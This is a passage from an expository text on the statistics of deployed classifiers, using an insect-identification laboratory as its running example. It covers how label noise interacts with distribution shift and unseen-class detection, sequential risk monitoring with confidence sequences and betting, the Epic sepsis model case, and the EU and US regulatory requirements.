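$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;(1-\pi)(1-\alpha-\mathrm{TV})=0.95\times0.87\approx82.7\%$$

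The shift alone would leave a guarantee of 87%, and the new species alone 85.5%.

Adding a detector doesn't necessarily raise this figure. Suppose the detector replaces the list with an alarm for 80% of new specimens and, on the calibration distribution, for 5% of known ones. For a known specimen, the output is wrong if the list misses the true species or the detector raises a false alarm, which happens at most 10% + 5% = 15% of the time before the shift and 18% after it. The share of correct outputs is then at least 0.95 × 82% + 0.05 × 80% = 81.9%, slightly less than without the detector. The actual result may be better, because some false alarms may replace lists that were already wrong. But when 5% of specimens are new, the guarantee improves only if the detector catches more than 95% of them.

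### Why label noise is not a fixed deduction

If up to 5% of the calibration labels are also wrong, the total variation distance grows by at most five points, and the guarantee falls to 0.95 × 82% = 77.9%. Subtracting these five points is valid but usually more than necessary, since random mistakes in calibration labels tend to raise coverage. The subtraction also accounts only for errors in the calibration labels. Wrong training labels don't affect the coverage guarantee, which holds for any classifier, but they do change the classifier. Its accuracy after a shift and its ability to detect new species can fall by much more than the share of wrong labels, or hardly at all.

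Wrong labels also distort the corrections for other problems. In the earlier label-shift example, a detector flagged 90% of stoneflies, 20% of other insects and 55% of the target, so stoneflies made up half the target. Suppose a tenth of the held-out source specimens recorded as stoneflies are really other insects. The laboratory then measures that the detector flags 83% of stoneflies instead of 90%, and it estimates their share of the target as 0.35/0.63 ≈ 56%, an error that more specimens would not remove.

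### When better source accuracy means worse target accuracy

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels can reverse accuracy-on-the-line, so that models with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy. This happens only when the classifier fits the wrong labels and the data has many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the true class.

Suppose tail shape determines the species, and one training mayfly is labeled "midge". Tail shape can't explain this label, so a classifier that fits every label has to memorize some irrelevant detail of the photograph, such as a speck on the tray. More data at the same noise rate contains more wrong labels, so the classifier uses more such details. On new source photographs, the effects of these details largely cancel, and accuracy can still improve because the classifier learns tail shape better. However,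 a new lamp may change many of the details at once.

The theorem considers a linear classifier that gives non-zero weight to k nuisance features. The shift adds a random amount to each of these features and leaves the relevant ones unchanged. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each nuisance weight has a size between τ and M.
- The average shift pushes against the classifier's decision. It lowers the score by at least γ times the sum of the weights' sizes.
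- The scores of inputs on the positive side of the boundary are at most C, which is less than τγk.

If the random shifts are independent and σ limits their spread, the probability that the shift reverses the decision on such an input satisfies

$$P(\text{reversal})\;\ge\;1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\tau\gamma k-C)^2}{2k\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

For example, suppose a mayfly has a score of 1.5 and the classifier uses 100 nuisance features with weights of size 0.1. If each feature shifts by an average of 0.25 in the harmful direction, with σ = 0.5, the score falls by 2.5 on average. The bound gives a reversal probability of at least 86%, and the exact value for Gaussian shifts is 98%. With 50 nuisance features, the average fall is 1.25 and the Gaussian probability is 24%.

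Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one relevant feature and 299 nuisance features. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, more data raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy. With clean labels, more data raised both. The test was severe because each shift was designed to harm the particular classifier being tested. More data clearly lowered target accuracy when the shift was within 45° of the most harmful direction, but this effect disappeared as the angle approached 90°. A random direction among 299 features is typically about 87° away, so an arbitrary change of lamp would probably not have this effect, though a change in a feature the classifier learned to rely on is more dangerous.

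The image experiments changed such a feature. In Colored MNIST, the feature was colour and the task was to tell whether a digit is below five. Networks of different widths fitted all the training labels. Source and target accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were wrong.

The second experiment used satellite images of five kinds of site. In 90% of the training images, the region of the world matched the label according to a fixed pairing, and half the labels were then corrupted. The target images were taken later and did not follow the pairing. Across more than 400 training runs, the results depended on whether the networks fitted the wrong labels:

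| Training condition | Relation between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean labels, all fitted | Positive |
| Noisy labels, all fitted | Negative |
| Noisy labels, not all fitted | Positive, but weaker |
| Noisy labels, no link between region and label | Almost none |

The third row includes networks whose training stopped early, as well as narrower and more strongly regularized ones. A laboratory with noisy labels should therefore avoid training until the network fits every label and then choosing the model with the best source accuracy, since that model may be among the worst on the second river. Stopping early reduces this risk, but a positive relation between source and target accuracy does not guarantee high target accuracy.

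### Training examples from classes that are not on the list

A technician whose list contains only mayflies and midges may record a caddisfly as a mayfly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels*, call this an open-set noisy label, because the specimen's true class is not one of the known classes. Such labels are common when developers collect images with a search engine and use the query as the label.

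Correction with a noise matrix fails here because the matrix has no row for caddisflies. Suppose technicians record half of them as mayflies and half as midges. With the earlier flip rates of 20% and 10%, the correction turns a 50% chance of the recorded label "mayfly" into a (0.5 − 0.1)/0.7 = 57% chance of a true mayfly, although the photograph shows a caddisfly. Adding a row for caddisflies doesn't solve the problem, because the frequencies of two recorded labels can't determine the probabilities of three true classes.

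Small-loss selection discards a caddisfly if its loss is high, which protects the classifier but also removes evidence of a new species. DivideMix instead replaces a suspicious label with the networks' predictions, so the caddisfly gets another label from the same list.

The method of Wang and colleagues keeps suspicious examples but gives them less influence:

1. Train the network briefly on all the data.
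2. Compare how densely other examples surround each example in feature space with how densely they surround its neighbours. An isolated example gets a high probability of being mislabelled.
3. Multiply the loss of each suspicious example by one minus this probability.
4. Train the features so that suspicious examples move away from apparently clean ones, and repeat the detection every ten passes through the data.

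The weights stay above zero because some isolated examples are correctly labelled and lie near a class boundary, where they are especially informative. Wang and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images with outside or badly damaged images and kept the old labels. Their method classified clean test images more accurately than forward correction, backward correction and the other methods they compared. The method may still fail if the new species forms a dense cluster of its own, because its members then won't look isolated.

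Open-set noise can also ruin a detector that is meant to find the new species. The PAC threshold rule for unlabelled deployment data requires a clean sample of known species. Suppose 1% of that sample belongs to the new species, which makes up 10% of deployment. If F_kn and F_un are again the shares of known and new specimens that score at or below the threshold, the rule's estimate of missed detections becomes

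$$\hat F_{\text{un}}=\frac{F_{\text{mix}}-0.9\,(0.99F_{\text{kn}}+0.01F_{\text{un}})}{0.1}=0.91F_{\text{un}}+0.09F_{\text{kn}}$$

To keep this estimate at or below 5%, the rule must choose a threshold with F_kn below 56%. It then raises a false alarm on at least 44% of known specimens, even if the score separates the two groups perfectly.

### Detectors built on noisily trained classifiers

Wrong labels among the known classes also make detection worse. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers, most of which had been trained on noisy labels. The median AUROC fell by more than five points when only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong.

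The table shows the AUROC of five scores with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. Gram, the detector that uses earlier layers, did best overall. Each value comes from the best combination of architecture, random seed and stopping point, so typical results are worse.

| Score | Clean labels (%) | 9% human errors (%) | 40% human errors (%) | 40% uniform errors (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis | 96.1 | 87.9 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
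| Gram | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 88.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.6 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 91.3 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 77.4 |
| Maximum softmax | 91.3 | 85.2 | 82.5 | 80.1 |

The last two columns have the same noise rate, and in general the type of noise made little difference to classification accuracy. For most detectors, however, uniform errors reduced detection performance more than human errors did. Uniform noise can therefore be the worst kind for detection, even though it leaves the best classifier unchanged. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that uniform errors lower the classifier's confidence on all known inputs, whereas human errors are concentrated on certain classes and images, so the classifier stays confident on the rest.

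Noisy labels also aggravate the tendency of detectors to confuse the classifier's mistakes with new classes. If a is the accuracy on known classes, AUROC splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}=a\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

The first term's AUROC measures how well a detector separates unseen-class inputs from correctly classified known inputs, and the second's measures how well it separates them from misclassified known inputs. For the maximum softmax probability, the median of the second AUROC was about 50%, no better than guessing. If the first AUROC is 92% and the second is 50%, noisy labels that reduce accuracy from 95% to 70% lower the overall AUROC from 89.9% to 79.4%, even though neither component has changed. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of at least 60% on misclassified inputs, and all four use features, either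 alone or with the final outputs.

Stopping training early improved nearly all the detectors. The Mahalanobis score worked better when its class means came from the large noisy training set than when they came from a small clean validation set. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't remove the problem. When pretrained networks learned half the species in a bird dataset or half the models in an aircraft dataset, noisy labels still made the other half harder to detect.

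*Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) reports that noise-robust training methods are "largely ineffective" for detecting unseen classes when applied directly. These methods are designed to correct the probabilities of the known classes, but a detector needs features that distinguish those classes from everything else. The paper therefore combines loss correction with a decomposition of the features into a low-rank and a sparse part.

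### A benchmark with all three conditions

Peng, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Label Noise using Prompt-Based Hyperbolic Meta-Learning in Open-Set Domain Generalization*, built a benchmark that combines the three problems. Each model trains on three domains with noisy labels, then must classify known classes and reject unseen ones in a fourth domain. In the PACS dataset, the domains are four visual styles, with six known classes and "person" as the unseen one. In DigitsDG, the domains are four styles of digits, with 0 to 5 known and 6 to 9 unseen.

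The benchmark uses symmetric noise at 20%, 50% and 80%, and asymmetric noise at 50%. Asymmetric noise tends to change a label to a class whose name has a similar meaning, as measured with a language model, so "horse" may become "dog". The baselines are six methods for noisy labels and six for open-set domain generalization, though only some appear in the DigitsDG tests.

The main metric, OSCR, is the probability that a random known-class input is correctly classified and gets a higher confidence score than a random unseen-class input. OSCR can't exceed the accuracy on known classes. With six known classes, random guessing gives 1/6 × 1/2 = 8.3%.

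The benchmark paper's own method, HyProMeta, combines three ideas:

- For each class and domain, it computes a central point, or prototype, in a curved feature space. Examples far from their class's prototype count as mislabelled and receive the label of the nearest prototype.
- It updates the network on one domain and then checks the result on two, so that training favours changes that help across domains.
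- It averages pairs of images from different classes, replaces part of each result with a learned pattern, and trains the network to assign these images to an extra "unknown" class.

On PACS with 20% noise, HyProMeta's OSCR was 48.2%. It fell to 40.6% without the prototype-based training and to 42.0% without the artificial unknowns.

EReLiFM, a newer method by Peng, Wen and colleagues (2025), instead identifies wrong labels from the history of each example's loss. It also trains a generative model on the images whose labels appear correct. This model generates the differences between domains and between classes, which EReLiFM adds to training images. The table gives OSCR for small convolutional networks, averaged over the four target domains. The baseline columns show the best result from each group in the 2024 paper.

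| Data and noise | Best noisy-label method (%) | Best open-set method (%) | HyProMeta (%) | EReLiFM (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PACS, symmetric 20% | 43.0 | 42.9 | 48.2 | 61.9 |
| PACS, symmetric 50% | 32.7 | 39.2 | 44.0 | 53.0 |
| PACS, symmetric 80% | 16.6 | 14.8 | 25.1 | 30.0 |
| PACS, asymmetric 50% | 30.5 | 29.6 | 37.8 | 46.0 |
| DigitsDG, symmetric 20% | 44.1 | 51.1 | 55.3 | 61.3 |
| DigitsDG, symmetric 50% | 33.4 | 43.1 | 44.1 | 47.2 |
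| DigitsDG, symmetric 80% | 9.3 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| DigitsDG, asymmetric 50% | 42.4 | 41.6 | 48.8 | 51.0 |

At 80% noise on DigitsDG, every method performs close to chance. With six classes, the correct label appears 20% of the time and each wrong label 16%, so the labels contain little information. At the same noise rate, asymmetric noise was harder than symmetric noise on PACS but easier for HyProMeta on DigitsDG, perhaps because digits with similar names don't look alike.

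EReLiFM's lead is large, but some of its figures may be unreliable. Its 61.9% on PACS includes an OSCR of 65.39% for cartoons, identical to the accuracy. The two could match only if the method perfectly separated correctly classified known images from unseen ones, so the OSCR may be a misprint. With a larger network, EReLiFM scored higher at 50% noise (63.2%) than at 20% (61.2%), which suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

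These scores are measurements and come with no guarantee, and the averages hide large differences between domains. At 20% noise on PACS, HyProMeta's OSCR was 66.0% on photographs but 26.5% on sketches. The artificial noise only swaps labels between known classes, and within a class the chance of a swap doesn't depend on the image. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover a laboratory whose technicians mislabel mainly blurred specimens, or one whose training data already contains a new species labelled as a known one.

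## Monitoring a classifier after deployment

A classifier that met its accuracy target at release can fail months later, when a new lamp, species or technician arrives. A single accuracy estimate, whether or not it uses labels, applies only to the period when its data were collected. A monitor processes data as they arrive and raises an alarm when the evidence shows that the error has risen too far. A false alarm is one raised while the error is still acceptable.

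### Harmful and harmless changes

The simplest monitor compares new inputs with old ones, but a change in the inputs is weak evidence about the error. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) applied an income classifier trained on Californian survey data to other parts of the United States. The average inputs in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts. The error fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

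Monitoring the inputs is no more reliable. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, altered images of handwritten digits in several ways. The only change that consistently harmed the classifier was moving the digit within the image, which looked like the mildest. The error can also rise when the inputs don't change, as in the example of the swapped database codes.

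Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test the error itself. The source risk R_S is the classifier's error under the original conditions, and R_k is its error at step k of deployment. The running test risk is the average so far, and an alarm is justified once it exceeds the source risk by more than a tolerated increase ε_tol:

$$\bar R_t=\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}R_k\;>\;R_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

An average over the whole deployment reacts slowly to a late change. Suppose the source risk is 10% and the tolerated increase is five points. If the error stays at 10% for 1,000 specimens and then jumps to 25%, the running risk takes another 500 specimens to pass 15%. Monitoring the current error avoids this delay, but there are fewer specimens to estimate it from.

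### Why repeated tests accumulate false alarms

Suppose the laboratory tolerates an error of 10% and wants to detect a rise to 15%. A one-sided Hoeffding test at a single fixed time, with a 5% limit on false alarms, raises an alarm if the measured error on n labelled specimens exceeds 10% by more than √(ln 20/(2n)). This margin shrinks to five percentage points at n ≈ 600. Even then, a true error of 15% triggers the alarm only about half the time, because the measured error is about as likely to fall below 15% as above it.

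The 5% limit applies to one test. If each monthly test on fresh specimens has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. Repeatedly testing a growing dataset also raises the chance of a false alarm. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the error rate of a standard confidence bound stayed within its 10% limit at any single sample size but quickly exceeded it under continuous monitoring.

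One remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests, for example by giving the i-th test a share of 6/(π²i²), since these shares add up to one. If the laboratory tests after every 50 specimens, the Hoeffding margin then does not shrink to five points until the 45th test, after 2,250 specimens. This correction is wasteful because it ignores the overlap in data between successive tests.

A confidence sequence takes that overlap into account. It is a series of bounds L_t that all hold at once with a chosen probability:

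$$P\big(\bar R_t\ge L_t\ \text{for all } t\big)\ge 1-\delta_T$$

A Hoeffding-type sequence tuned to be tightest near the relevant sample size reaches the five-point margin after about 800 specimens.

The source risk is also uncertain, so Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper bound U_S for it, which fails with probability at most δ_S. They raise an alarm when L_t exceeds U_S + ε_tol. A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, so its probability is at most δ_S + δ_T, however long the monitoring lasts. With a suitable sequence, this guarantee holds even if the deployment data keep drifting, provided the examples are independent and the loss is bounded.

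### Testing by betting

Another way to get a limit that holds at every time is to bet against the claim that the error is acceptable. Let c be the tolerated error, and let z_i be 1 if the classifier gets specimen i wrong and 0 otherwise. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake g_i between 0 and 1/c before it learns z_i. After t specimens its wealth is

$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+g_i(z_i-c)\big)$$

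While the error is at most c, no choice of stakes makes the wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. To keep this probability at or below 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

With c = 10% and a stake of 0.556, each mistake multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each correct answer by 0.944. At an error of 10%, the average factor is exactly 1. At 15%, the wealth grows by about 1.2% per specimen and reaches 20 after roughly 245 specimens. Betting beats Hoeffding's inequality here because it uses the low variance of rare mistakes, and because this stake is the best one for an error of 15%. Continuous monitoring still needs more specimens than a single test at a fixed time. An exact binomial test at one fixed time has about a 50% chance of detecting the same rise with a little over 100 specimens.

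A fixed stake also loses wealth while the classifier performs well. After 200 specimens at an error of 5%, the wealth in the example is about 0.001, and recovering takes about 550 specimens at an error of 15%. Cao describes a rule that resets the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Resetting weakens the guarantee. For an alarm threshold A, the chance of a false alarm within the first m specimens is at most m/A, which is 1% over 1,000 specimens when A = 100,000. With that threshold, detecting an error of 15% takes about 940 labels, and detecting 20% takes about 260. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly finds that the expected delay shrinks as the rise in error grows.

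### A changing rate of unseen classes

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to monitor the current error instead of the running average. The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift and doesn't require independent examples, but it needs a label at every step. It adjusts the size of its bets to recent results and bets nothing while the recent error is below the limit.

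In one experiment, Timans and colleagues monitored a detector of unseen classes. The known inputs were CIFAR-10 images, the unseen ones were photographs of house numbers, and the share of unseen inputs rose in steps of five percentage points. The monitored error counted both known images that the detector rejected and unseen ones that it accepted, with a limit of 10%. The researchers ran a separate bet for every possible detection threshold. As the share of unseen inputs rose, the bets ruled out more and more thresholds until none was left. Comparing the measured average error with the 10% limit caused many false alarms. Betting kept false alarms within their own limit and raised alarms sooner than the other methods that did so. The guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover a threshold that the laboratory picks from those that remain.

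The laboratory can also bet on the share of specimens its detector rejects, which needs no labels. Suppose the detector rejects 5% of specimens from known classes and 80% from unseen ones. If a share π of all specimens comes from unseen classes, the detector rejects 5% + 0.75π of the total. To get an alarm when π exceeds 10%, the laboratory bets against the claim that the rejected share is at most 12.5%.

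This works only while the two rejection rates stay the same. If a new lamp doubles the rate for known specimens to 10%, the rejected share is 13.5% even at π = 5%, and the monitor will eventually raise a false alarm about new species. If a new species looks like a known one, the detector accepts it, so the rejected share barely changes and the monitor raises no alarm. Having an expert identify a random sample of both rejected and accepted specimens would reveal either problem.

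### Monitoring without deployment labels

Some deployed models update their own parameters on unlabelled inputs, which is called test-time adaptation. This can help a model cope with a shift, but the model can also collapse and assign every input to the same class. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to monitor such models using labelled source data and no deployment labels.

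They call a prediction uncertain if its maximum softmax probability is below a threshold. The error is exactly the share of uncertain predictions, minus those that are uncertain but correct, plus those that are confident but wrong. The last two shares are unknown in deployment. Schirmer and colleagues assume that the uncertain but correct share exceeds its source value by no more than the share of confident mistakes. For ordinary classification errors, this implies

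$$\text{deployment error}\;\ge\;P_T(\text{uncertain})-P_S(\text{uncertain and correct})$$

If 30% of deployment predictions are uncertain and 8% of source predictions were uncertain but correct, the error rate is at least 22%. The method then uses a confidence sequence for this lower bound to raise the alarm. Adaptation can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, so the method recalibrates the uncertainty threshold on source data after each update.

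The assumption can fail, and only deployment labels can reveal when it does. Suppose a new lamp makes the classifier uncertain about insects that it still identifies correctly, so that 20% of its predictions are uncertain but correct and only 2% are confident mistakes. The true error is then 30 − 20 + 2 = 12%, but the supposed lower bound is still 22%.

In experiments with a tolerated increase of five points, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps on severely corrupted ImageNet images for every adaptation method tested. It raised no alarm on satellite images where the error rose but remained below the limit, and it detected a deliberately induced collapse. The assumption held in most tests but failed throughout for the unadapted model on the severely corrupted images. For methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty was too weak a signal, and distance to the nearest class prototype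 worked better.

### Combining a few true labels with many predicted ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid such an assumption by requiring at least one true label at each step. A second model labels the remaining inputs, and the true labels correct its bias. In the simplest version,

$$\text{estimated error}=\underbrace{\text{error by predicted labels}}_{\text{unlabelled inputs}}+\underbrace{\text{true error}-\text{error by predicted labels}}_{\text{labelled inputs}}$$

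Suppose the classifier disagrees with the second model on 12% of the unlabelled specimens. On the labelled ones, it disagrees with the second model on 11% and with the expert on 15%. The estimated error rate is 12 + 15 − 11 = 16%. This estimate is correct on average even if the second model is poor, because its bias cancels. A good second model makes the estimate less variable, which tightens the confidence sequence and triggers the alarm sooner. The method can also reduce the weight on the predicted labels if they were unhelpful in earlier steps.

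The tests used one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step and allowed false alarms with a probability of up to 25%, which is lenient. On increasingly noisy CIFAR-10 images, the running risk passed the risk limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which uses only true labels, at about step 800. A label-free monitor raised none in the period tested. When a language model began to receive questions that it couldn't answer, the risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the true-label method at about step 530. Predicted labels therefore shortened the delay by 12% to 20%. A better second model also led to earlier alarms, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small open model.

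### Scarce, late, selective and wrong labels

Cao studies how to use a limited number of labels. If the laboratory labels every hundredth specimen, a change just after one label goes unnoticed until the next. Cao proves that rules that choose what to label using only past labels cannot avoid this kind of delay. (Language models helped develop the proofs.) Using the inputs to decide when to label can help, while the alarm still depends only on the labels.

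On two US survey tasks, the best of three label-only rules took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as this input-triggered rule to detect harmful shifts. But the input-triggered rule did far worse when the error rose and the inputs stayed the same. On one task, with a budget of 0.2%, it raised no alarm within 200,000 steps in any of 500 runs. A label-only rule failed in two runs, and a combination of both rules failed in 49. The trigger also reacted to the harmless shift in DC, where it requested more than 99% of the labels.

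Late labels delay the alarm but don't cause false alarms, unless the delay depends on whether the classifier was right. If difficult specimens are identified last, the early labels understate the error. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) addresses late labels by requesting labels for some inputs in a recent window and computing an upper bound on the current error. When that bound exceeds the limit, the system switches to a safe fallback. This is stricter than waiting for a lower bound to exceed the limit, since a lower bound may stay below the limit only because there are too few labels.

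Labeling only selected examples can invalidate the guarantee. If a taxonomist checks only low-confidence photographs, the measured error may be 30% when the overall error is 8%. The laboratory can correct for this if it selects photographs at random with known probabilities. For example, it could check half of the low-confidence photographs and a twentieth of the others, and weight their losses by 2 and 20. These weights add variance, which delays alarms, as importance weights do.

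Wrong labels distort a monitor in the same way that they distort a test score. In a two-class problem with a true error of 8% and 5% of labels flipped at random, the measured error is 12.2%, so a monitor with a 10% limit will eventually raise a false alarm. Raising the limit to 15% restores the guarantee against false alarms but delays the detection of real problems. A monitor also can't detect mistakes that the classifier shares with the technician who labels the data. The method of Zhang and colleagues has this limitation too, because it treats the technician's labels as true.

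### A sepsis model in hospitals

When local checks come late, a classifier can be in wide use before hospitals learn that it performs worse than reported. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients by their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer, Epic Systems, had reported an AUROC of 76% to 83%, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) found 63% in 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019.

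At the alert threshold studied, Epic's model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet flagged 18% of all hospitalizations. Because only 7% of hospitalizations involved sepsis, 12% of the alerts were correct. Distribution shift may not explain all of the gap between Epic's results and the hospital's, because the two may also have defined sepsis differently.

The same hospital later had a clearer case of shift. In April 2020 it switched the alerts off because the pandemic had changed its patient population and the model was raising spurious alerts (Finlayson et al., 2021). Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

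### What regulators require

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifetime (Article 15). Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. They must also collect and analyse performance data after release (Article 72), and organizations that use the systems must monitor them (Article 26). Article 10 requires training and test data to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Act does not set a general numerical limit on errors or prescribe a statistical test.

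These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

In the United States, manufacturers of AI medical devices can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes in advance. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the changes, how they will be tested and their likely effects. The manufacturer can then retrain a model within the plan without a new submission. Draft guidance from January 2025 also recommends plans for monitoring performance after release, but FDA guidance is not legally binding.
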